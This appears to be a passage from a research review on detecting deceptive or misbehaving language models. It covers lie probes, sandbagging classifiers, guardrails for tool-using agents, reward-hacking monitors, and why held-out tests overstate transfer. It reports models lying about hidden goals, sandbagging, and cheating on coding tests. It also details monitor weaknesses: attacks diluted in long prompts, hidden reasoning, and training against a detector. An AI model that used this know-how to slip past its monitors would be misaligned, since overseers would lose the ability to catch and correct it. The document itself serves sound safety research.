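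A later study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), got much better results with more data and a larger probe. Its dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, and its strongest probe is a small neural network that reads six layers at once, across every token of the last exchange. The transcripts contain falsehoods that a reader can identify from the conversation or from common knowledge, so the labels don't depend on which model the probe will monitor. Developers can reuse the data to refit the probe for each new model.

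The researchers then compared two model organisms that deny having a certain hidden goal. One is telling the truth and the other is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor would have had almost no evidence to tell them apart. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

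### Detectors that learn to recognise the model

When a test compares two models, a detector may respond to which model wrote the text rather than to whether the text is deceptive. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) reports an extreme case in sandbagging classifiers that read embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a piece of text). The classifiers caught 89% of the deceptive cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

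In the control that exposed the problem, the researchers tested whether the classifiers could tell one model's honest text from another's. A lie detector should do no better than chance on this task, because neither set contains lies. The classifiers separated the two sets accurately, so they must have learned what each model's writing looks like. Recognizing the model's writing had been enough to get most of the answers right in the original test.

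A prompted monitor had a related fault. It tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. An operator who replaced a strong model with a weaker but honest one might see more alarms because the new model made more mistakes.

Lin and colleagues recommend testing detectors on honest and deceptive text from the same model, controlling for correctness, and always comparing honest texts with each other. They also tried asking the model the same question in several ways and looking for inconsistent answers, a method that is described in *Same Question, Different Lies* and is less prone to these faults. It caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate.

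The probes in *Telling FIBS* hold up fairly well against this objection. The probe hadn't seen either organism in training, so it couldn't have learned to tell them apart, although one organism's scores might have moved in the right direction by luck. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could distinguish transcripts about a model's real hidden goal from transcripts about other goals. The AUROC reached 0.997, and recognising the model wouldn't help with this test because it compares transcripts within a single model.

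### Moving a probe without refitting it

A developer with no labelled examples from the new model can't refit a probe, but it may be possible to carry the old one across. The trick is to describe each case by how similar it is to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors, which every model processes. If h(x) is a model's activation vector for case x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, the new description is

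r(x) = [sim(h(x), h(a₁)), …, sim(h(x), h(aₖ))]

where sim measures the angle between two vectors. This list has k numbers however large the model is, and the fifth number always compares the case with the fifth anchor. A probe trained on these lists from one model can therefore read the lists from another.

*Rift* used 48 anchors to move lie probes between three small models from different families (Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2). Across the six possible moves, the AUROC averaged 0.933. It averaged 0.821 when the style of lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, a probe trained on lies in English scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

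The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, at about 73 tokens against 43 in the language test, so the probes might have been responding to length. When the honest prompts were padded with filler to match, the results across languages stayed the same, and probes moved between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90. Scores for moves involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. One fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The filler also disturbed Phi-3's activations much more than the other models', so it isn't clear whether the original result depended on length or the padding spoiled the test.

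Every lie in these tests still followed an instruction to play a role or to bluff. A probe could learn to spot such instructions in any language and on any model, so padding doesn't settle the earlier worry about templates either.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried the same idea on ordinary safety monitoring, along with trivia and mathematics. They computed the angles over all of a model's layers at once, so they didn't have to guess which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. Their safety probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, would call a model's reply unsafe. They measured how much of a probe's advantage over guessing survived the move:

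share kept = (A_moved − 0.5) / (A_same − 0.5)

Here A_moved is the AUROC of a probe brought from another model, and A_same is the AUROC of a probe trained on the target model. The average share kept was at least 85%, but it varied a lot by task. Probes that predicted the correct answers to two-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, kept 99%. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful topics, moved probes kept 81%, with AUROC falling from 0.949 to 0.864, even though the researchers had picked the source model whose probe transferred best among the other models. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, moved probes kept 58%, with AUROC falling from 0.891 to 0.725. A probe trained on the target model did well there, so the information was present but the moved probe missed it. The safety labels came from a text classifier, so these results don't cover misbehaviour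 that the text conceals.

Another method, model stitching, maps one model's activations onto another's. It had similarly uneven results in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). Probes moved between two very small models worked reasonably well on most datasets but failed on those about code and language. Retraining the probes fixed both failures.

### The same model after more training

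A probe can also stop working on the model it was built for, once a developer trains that model further. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, built probes on two models and tested them, unchanged, after altering the models in up to twelve ways. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43–54% of cases, while quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, did so in only 1–3%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with drops of that size in 57% of all cases. Probes that distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe had such drops in 8%.

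The relevant information had usually moved within the activations rather than disappeared. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The old probes could also be repaired without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model, learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC or raising AUROC above 0.70.

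A probe's score changes only when the activations move along its weight vector, so perpendicular shifts don't affect it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a base model's probes unchanged to models derived from it, and they still worked even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated.

An update can also make a probe's threshold unreliable even when the probe ranks prompts almost as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them unchanged across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria for a stale probe flagged none of the updates.

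The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first phase of the study and in two of the nine in the second. In one other second-phase test it fell by half or more, which suggests the probe was flagging too little. The two phases used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so Shire and Kim couldn't tell which of these caused the difference.

Further training can weaken text monitors as well, because it changes what the model writes. This matters most when a detector is part of the training. A developer might penalise a model whenever one detector flags its work as suspicious, and hold out a second detector to check the result. In July 2026, researchers tested whether the second detector stays reliable. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on, and subtracted one monitor's suspicion score from the model's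 reward. They then measured how well other monitors could still tell cheating from honest work. The monitors were a weaker and a stronger language model, each with and without access to the chain of thought, and two probes. The probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so they could get worse only if the text had changed.

The researchers measured the gap between the average scores for cheating and for honest work, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, this gap, d′, converts directly to AUROC:

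AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training against a probe weakened all the language-model monitors, and training against the weaker language model weakened the probes. Training against the stronger one seemed to make most of the other monitors better. In one run against the weaker model, the stronger model's d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which took its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.81. It still gave cheating high scores, but it now gave honest solutions high scores too. The weaker monitors and the probes ended up no better than chance.

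These results come from a few dozen runs of one model in one environment, and the error bars are wide. Most monitors also lost a little accuracy even when no monitor affected the reward. The results still give developers good reason to retest the second detector after training, even if it wasn't used in training.

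## Does a detector built for chat work on agents that use tools?

Detectors built for chat often miss most of the harm that agents do, partly because they learned to recognise harmful language and an agent can do harm without using any. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a user who asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list includes a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer with that name. The agent assumes that people mostly send money to coworkers, pays the coworker and reports success. A chat filter would flag none of the messages, even though the money may have gone to the wrong person.

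### What changes when a model can act

The harm in this example results from an action, and a detector can recognise it only by combining several steps. The request named one person, the search found three, and the agent paid without asking which one the user meant. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) likewise says that the safety of tool-using agents can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate to each other.

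The Shanghai researchers label the record of an agent's steps, t₁ to tₙ, by a simple rule:

record is unsafe ⇔ at least one step tᵢ is unsafe

Chat guardrails, which are detectors fine-tuned to classify prompts or replies, mostly check only the last message. They can therefore miss an unauthorised payment at step four of an agent's record if the last message is polite. Even a detector that reads the whole record has to find a little evidence in a lot of ordinary text, because the other steps are usually harmless.

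What counts as unsafe also depends on the task. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it. An agent's record can also contain alarming text and still be safe, as when the agent opens a web page with a planted instruction to steal passwords and ignores the instruction. A detector that reacts to the text alone would raise a false alarm. *RePolicy* (2026) tests general-purpose models with a prompt under which harmful text from a user or a tool doesn't make a record unsafe if the agent refuses it or handles it safely.

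### Chat guardrails on agent records

The Shanghai researchers compared chat guardrails with general language models on ATBench, a set of 500 synthetic agent records, half of them unsafe. The records average about nine turns and together involve 1,575 different tools. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Detector | Type | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
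|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat guardrail | 6.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat guardrail | 10.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Chat guardrail | 16.4% | 0% |
| PolyGuard | Chat guardrail | 87.6% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | General model | 28.0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | General model | 52.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | 80.8% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 97.6% | 18% |
| AgentDoG (Qwen3-4B) | Trained on agent records | 95.6% | 10% |

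Every record that the Llama Guard models and Qwen3Guard flagged was unsafe, but they flagged few records. *AgentDoG* attributes the low detection rates to guardrails missing unsafe steps in the middle of a record. It suggests that general models do better because they follow the instructions for the new task, while many guardrails were not trained on agent records.

Not all general models work well, though. QwQ-32B missed most of the unsafe records, and the small Qwen3-4B raised many false alarms. Training Qwen3-4B on agent records brought its detection rate close to GPT-5.2's, with fewer false alarms.

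Some of the models had an advantage on ATBench. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ-32B were among the four models that helped label it, although people checked the cases where those models disagreed. AgentDoG's training data came from the same process as ATBench, but with different tools. On ASSE-Safety, an older benchmark from another group, the AgentDoG version of Qwen3-4B detected only 77% of unsafe records. But GPT-5.2 detected 74% and Llama Guard 3 just 25%, so the gap between chat guardrails and the best general models appears outside ATBench too.

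Chat data can help train a detector for agents, as it did when Martin and Roger used conversations about cyberattacks. But an ordinary chat dataset contains no tool calls, so no statistical adjustment of chat results can show how a detector will handle tool calls.

### Training on one case in several formats

A guardrail trained on agent records can fail when the format changes again. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, compared detectors on three benchmarks. Besides ATBench, they used PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an agent's record breaks a stated policy, and DynaBench, which asks whether an interaction breaks a rule that changes from case to case. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

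F1 = 2 · true alarms / (2 · true alarms + false alarms + misses)

The table gives F1 as a percentage.

| Detector | Made for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy checks | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
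| UniGuard 0.6B | Several formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard was the best detector on its own benchmark and the worst on ATBench. (Scores on ATBench aren't comparable between the two papers. The Shanghai researchers reported an F1 of 93.0 for AgentDoG 4B, against 71.1 here.)

The guardrails' confidence was unreliable too. Expected calibration error measures this by sorting cases into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right:

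ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and n the total. If a detector is 95% sure of every verdict but right only 60% of the time, its error is 35 points. Every public guardrail in the study had an error above 30 points on at least one benchmark. This matters for cascades, where confident mistakes never reach the stronger model.

To make a detector less dependent on format, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite each one as a longer conversation, as logs of an agent using tools, and as logs of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the rewrites and the original prompts and replies, a total of 8,482 examples.

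Besides ordinary classification, the training rewards the model for representing versions of the same case similarly. The model turns each example i into a vector zᵢ, and the training reduces this quantity for every pair of examples i and p that come from the same case and have the same label:

−log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

The sum runs over the other examples in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model must separate them. The quantity is small when zᵢ is closer to z_p than to the vectors of other cases. Another part of the training compares the model's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability the model gives to the correct label on the other versions, and penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

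The resulting detector, UniGuard, scored an average of 45 F1 points higher than the model it started from, and its calibration error was 35 points lower. On the original chat benchmarks, F1 fell by 0.35 points on average. Leaving out the comparison of vectors lowered F1 by 20.5 points on the new benchmarks. Leaving out the confidence training barely changed F1 but raised the calibration error by 18 to 28 points.

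The confidence training also made a confidence threshold carry over better to new benchmarks. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would decide at least 80% of the cases in its development data and leave the rest undecided. On the three new benchmarks, the full version still decided 73–78% of cases. Without the confidence training, it decided only 34–42%, so a company that had planned for reviewers to check a fifth of cases would have needed them to check about three fifths.

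These results don't show that a chat detector works on agents without agent data, because about 70% of the training examples were agent logs. ATBench differed from the training data only in its log format and its cases. Versions of the same case also don't always match closely. In one published example, the single-agent log is unsafe because the agent picks a malicious tool, while the multi-agent log is unsafe because a reviewing agent ignores a privacy flag.

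F1 can also be misleadingly high for a detector that raises too many alarms. On a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe, like the Shanghai version of ATBench, flagging every case gives an F1 of 66.7, about the same as UniGuard's score. UniGuard does seem to have some skill, since its F1 rose to 75 on the cases where it was confident enough to decide. But a company would need to know its false-alarm rate before relying on it.

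### Catching reward hacking in tool-use sessions

General models also seem to do worse on agents, at least when detecting reward hacking. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put 92,761 rows from eleven public reward hacking datasets into a common format. They then had six language models judge 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. Two of these datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain sessions in which an agent uses tools over many turns. The other four mostly contain shorter coding and writing tasks.

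| Model | Accuracy, other sources | Accuracy, tool-use sources | AUROC, other sources | AUROC, tool-use sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 0.805 | 0.871 |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable through the public interface before the researchers could test it on MALT. The four strongest models in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the tool-use sources. Their detection rates fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so most of the extra errors were missed cheating. AUROC also fell, so a new threshold wouldn't have fully fixed the problem. GPT-5 Nano did better on the tool-use sources, but it was a poor detector overall and flagged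 35% of honest responses.

Quan and colleagues call this comparison descriptive because the sources differ in more than tool use. They also differ in their tasks, transcript lengths, kinds of cheating, how researchers got models to cheat and how they checked the labels. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would present the same misconduct with and without tools. Pham and colleagues built data of roughly that kind, but used it to train and tune their detector. The Quan study also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, so its results may not apply to the longest sessions.

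Fine-tuning a detector on other sources raised its average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but the effect varied by source. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. AUROC rose from 0.881 to 0.937 on MALT and from 0.716 to 0.742 on TRACE. These are the two tool-use sources, and each was in the training data when the other was tested. On School of Reward Hacks, a collection of short tasks, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

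The trained detector's mistakes also became more confident. Its negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors, rose from 0.550 to 1.373 even though the ranking had improved.

Changing the form of the response caused a much bigger failure. After training on either free-form responses or multiple-choice questions, the model did no better than chance on the other. Training on free-form responses raised AUROC to 0.997 on those responses but lowered it from 0.587 to 0.445 on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. Training on multiple choice raised AUROC to 0.999 there but lowered it from 0.783 to 0.492 on free-form responses. The kind of misbehaviour also changed with the form, since sycophancy appears only in the multiple-choice questions.

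### How long transcripts hide the evidence

A detector that works on short text can fail simply because the text is longer. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on similar requests hidden in long prompts padded with software code. Some of these prompts ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A simple probe that averages its score over every token missed 13.69% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99.13% of those in long prompts.

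The averaging explains the failure. Suppose an attack takes up m tokens of a prompt with n tokens, attack tokens score a and harmless tokens score h. The prompt's score is then

score = h + (m/n) · (a − h)

Suppose a probe gives each of an attack's 200 tokens a score of 5 and each harmless token a score of −1, and an alarm goes off when the average over the prompt is above 0. In a 400-token prompt, the average is 2, so the alarm goes off. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9987, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe still gives every attack token a score of 5, but the alarm goes off only in prompts shorter than 1,200 tokens.

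A better method is to average over a short window, slide the window along the prompt and keep the highest average:

score = max over t of (1/w) · Σⱼ sⱼ, for j from t − w + 1 to t

where sⱼ is the score of token j and w is the width of the window. With a window of ten tokens, the attack in the example scores 5 however much code surrounds it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses ten-token windows in this way, but gives more weight to the tokens that it has learned to treat as important.

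Taking the maximum score across windows makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because each extra window is another chance for one. If one harmless window in a million exceeds the threshold, a harmless 400-token prompt almost never raises an alarm. With 900,000 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still grow with length.

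| How the probe combines tokens | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Maximum of a running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Maximum of weighted windows (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
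| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Taking the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The windows gave a much better balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Training on long prompts worked slightly better still, but took 22 times the resources.

Other studies found similar effects. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detecting made-up facts, taking a maximum beat averaging by 8.1 points of AUROC on one model when answers could run to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points at 1,024 tokens. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) recommends adding a separate set of long examples to detectors that compare a prompt with stored examples. This improved results on longer prompts without harming those on short ones.

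Dilution also affects guardrails that read text, even though they don't average scores. A language model's "attention" determines how much each token influences its answer. *LongGuard* (2026) measured how much attention six guardrails gave to an unsafe passage when they reached a verdict. As the harmless text around the passage grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the passage's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five. When the researchers instead filled the space by repeating the unsafe passage, its share rose, so the drop was caused by the harmless text rather than by length itself.

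A larger context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, doesn't solve this. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) gave complete logs of agent activity, most of them under 100,000 tokens, to a monitor that could read a million. The monitor still missed attacks among the routine messages, but it caught more attacks when it received only a small selection of the messages.

Kramár and colleagues tested prompts about cyber misuse, not agents with tools. An agent's transcript is also long and mostly harmless, so averaging should cause the same trouble there. But a windowed maximum works best when a short stretch of text reveals the attack. The selected probe did worse when malice emerged gradually over a conversation, missing 26% of those attacks. In the Zhang Wei example, the tokens that issue the payment look ordinary, so a probe could catch the mistake only if the activations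 at those tokens also reflected the earlier search result.

### Watching actions without the reasoning

An agent's reasoning often shows what its actions leave unclear, such as a plan to fake a test result. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a monitor performs without seeing this reasoning. They collected 3,632 sessions in which three leading models cheated on command-line tasks, and 2,352 sessions of honest work. In the most common form of cheating, the agent wrote a program that passed every test but contained no real logic.

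GPT-5.4 judged three versions of each cheating session. One was complete, one had its reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of cheating, and one contained only the tool calls and their results.

| What the monitor saw | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning and actions | 0.968 | 82% |
| Rewritten reasoning and actions | 0.947 | 62% |
| Actions and results only | 0.917 | 44% |

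At a threshold that a company might use, the monitor went from missing fewer than one cheat in five to missing more than half, even though the fall in AUROC looks small. The loss also depended on the agent. With the reasoning removed, AUROC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's cheating and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

These figures may not match how well a monitor that sees only actions would work in practice. The honest sessions have the same average score in all three comparisons, so Bercovich and colleagues apparently removed reasoning only from the cheating sessions. A company that hid reasoning from its monitor would hide it in honest sessions too, which could change the false-alarm rate. The researchers also told the agents to look for ways around the tests. An agent that cheats without such an instruction may say less about it in its reasoning, and hiding that reasoning would then reduce detection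 less.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in a different kind of model, one that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. Monitors given only the final output did much worse than those given the reasoning. In several examples, the reasoning showed that a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer, but the answer didn't mention the hint.

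Reasoning in a transcript can also make a weaker monitor perform worse. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.779 to 0.849. GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816. Monitors given only the reasoning did much worse than those given the full transcript, with AUROCs between 0.588 and 0.655.

Anthropic withholds this evidence from its Claude Code monitor so that the agent can't persuade the monitor to change its verdict. Bercovich and colleagues' results suggest that this could make detection much worse, though their monitor also received the results of tool calls and used different instructions. A company that changes the information its monitor receives should test the monitor again, even if the model and the tasks stay the same.

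### Safe behaviour may depend more closely on the task

Better training may not remove all of these difficulties. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the relationship between a task and how to do it safely can be more complicated than the relationship between a task and how to do it without regard to safety. If so, an agent that has learned to do some tasks safely will find it harder to work out how to do a new task safely than how to do it at all.

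They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which an agent steers a system towards a goal. The task is a matrix Q that describes which states of the system are costly, and the agent must learn the best control rule K(Q) for each task. The safe version of the rule also has to perform well under the worst possible disturbances. To measure how complicated the relationship is, the researchers use the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which the rule can change for a given change in the task:

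Lip(K) = max ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

(Strictly, this is a least upper bound.) When the constant is large, two similar tasks can need very different rules, so examples from one reveal less about the other. The theorem states that, under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_unsafe)

Here A describes how the system's state carries over from one moment to the next, B describes how actions affect that state, and R describes how heavily actions are penalized. The number α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how A, B and R align. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.01, the safe rule's constant must be at least 16.7 times as large as the unsafe rule's. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the safe rule is more complicated. But in simulations the safe rule was consistently more complicated,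 even where the theorem's conditions failed.

The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table shows how far the agents' actions were from their teachers'. Each setting uses a different scale.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Simulated drone | Avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
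| Simulated drone | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer-records agent | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The customer-records agent was a small language model that filled in forms in a simulated web browser. It learned to copy two teachers, one that ignored safety and one that acted safely. The safe teacher took precautions that depended on the task, such as warning the user about an invalid email address or telling the user before saving personal information. The agent copied both teachers about equally well on the tasks it had trained on, but on new tasks its error rose by about 7% with the teacher that ignored safety and by 57% with the safe one.

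Slutzky and colleagues studied agents that learn by imitation, not detectors, so applying their argument to detectors is an inference. It is somewhat plausible, because a detector that judges whether a payment was safe also needs information about what safe behaviour looks like in that task. But a detector's job is easier in one respect, since it only has to recognise a bad action, not find a good one. It may also be able to read the rules for the task it is judging.

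An experiment by Pham and colleagues fits the argument, although they didn't design it as a test. They added training examples based on policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set. F1 rose from 64.8 to 70.3 on that benchmark, but by only 0.1 points on ATBench and 0.4 on DynaBench, where the rules were different.

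## Why do ordinary held-out tests overstate transfer?

Developers usually test a detector on cases they kept out of its training, but those cases tend to come from the same datasets as the training cases. A detector can then score well partly by recognising the datasets, which won't help it with a new one. When researchers keep an entire dataset out of training and test on that instead, scores usually fall.

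### What a random split tests

In a random split, a developer pools and shuffles all the labelled cases, trains the detector on perhaps 80% and tests it on the rest. Five-fold cross-validation does this five times, testing on a different fifth each time. The test cases are always new, but the detector has trained on others from the same sources. If a team split HackTrace's coding sessions this way, the test would measure how well a monitor handles more coding sessions by Qwen3-8B.

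Suppose a team collects 1,000 jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules) and 1,000 harmless office emails. Every email starts with "Subject:" and no jailbreak does. A detector that only checks for that word can give every jailbreak a score of 1 and every email a score of 0, so its AUROC on a random held-out split is 1.0. The team then uses the detector on emails that contain hidden instructions for an AI assistant and harmless requests for short stories. The malicious emails all score 0 and the story requests all score 1, so the AUROC is 0.

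The datasets don't have to be all harmful or all harmless for this to matter. Take two datasets of equal size, with a harmful share of p in one and 1 − p in the other, and a detector that recognises only which dataset a case came from. If we draw a random harmful case and a random harmless one, the detector ranks them correctly with probability p² and gives them the same score with probability 2p(1 − p). Ties count half, so

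AUROC = p² + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

With harmful shares of 90% and 10%, a detector that knows nothing about harm scores 0.90.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this matters for detectors of malicious prompts. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. These included jailbreaks, direct requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Fomin trained a simple probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the end of the user's message.

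Under five-fold cross-validation, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, training the probe on all but one dataset, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The AUROC fell to 0.912, which means the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could also compare the probe's accuracy on a dataset with and without training on that dataset. (The two columns use different samples from each dataset.)

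| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

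Because the Enron emails are all harmless, the drop there means the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. An operator who relied on the first figure would get about twenty times as many false alarms as expected.

Fomin repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 27B and two small Qwen models. Cross-validation gave an AUROC of at least 0.996 on all four models, but the leave-one-dataset-out figures were 8.0 to 16.5 points lower. The datasets on which the probe failed also varied by model. With Llama, it caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, but with the smallest Qwen model it caught none.

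The overall AUROC of 0.912 needs careful interpretation because it combines scores from different probes. Of the 17 test sets (Fomin merged two related datasets), 11 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. AUROC can't be calculated for those sets individually, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17. But each test used a separately trained probe, and a score of 0.4 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.4 from another. For example, one probe might give a harmless prompt 0.1 and a malicious one 0.3, while a second gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Each probe ranks its own prompts perfectly, but the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the first probe's malicious prompt scores below the second's harmless one.

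*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) ran the test with 29 datasets and five probe designs, and pooling made a noticeable difference. One design had an average AUROC of 0.918 on the seven datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, but a pooled AUROC of 0.810. Even without pooling, scores were lower than in ordinary testing. The five designs averaged between 0.81 and 0.92 on those seven datasets, while a simple probe had scored 0.998 under cross-validation. That simple probe's detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 38.9%, even though the researchers reset its threshold for each new dataset.

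The worst failure was on APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations between users and an agent with tools. When David and colleagues left it out of training, all five designs flagged more than 97% of its conversations.

### Looking for shortcuts

A detector can exploit differences between datasets only if its inputs reveal them, and they do. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time when given Llama's activations.

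To find out which features the malicious-prompt detector relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which ideally represents one concept. One feature responds to toxic role-play, for example, and another to talk of explosives. Fomin trained a probe on these features, retrained it with each dataset left out, and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived in the worst case:

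rⱼ = min over i of [wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ with all datasets]

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j, and rⱼ is its retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and this stays at about 1.9 when most of the datasets are left out one at a time but falls to 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.03, so it was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. A negative retention means the feature counts as evidence for the opposite label when a dataset is left out.

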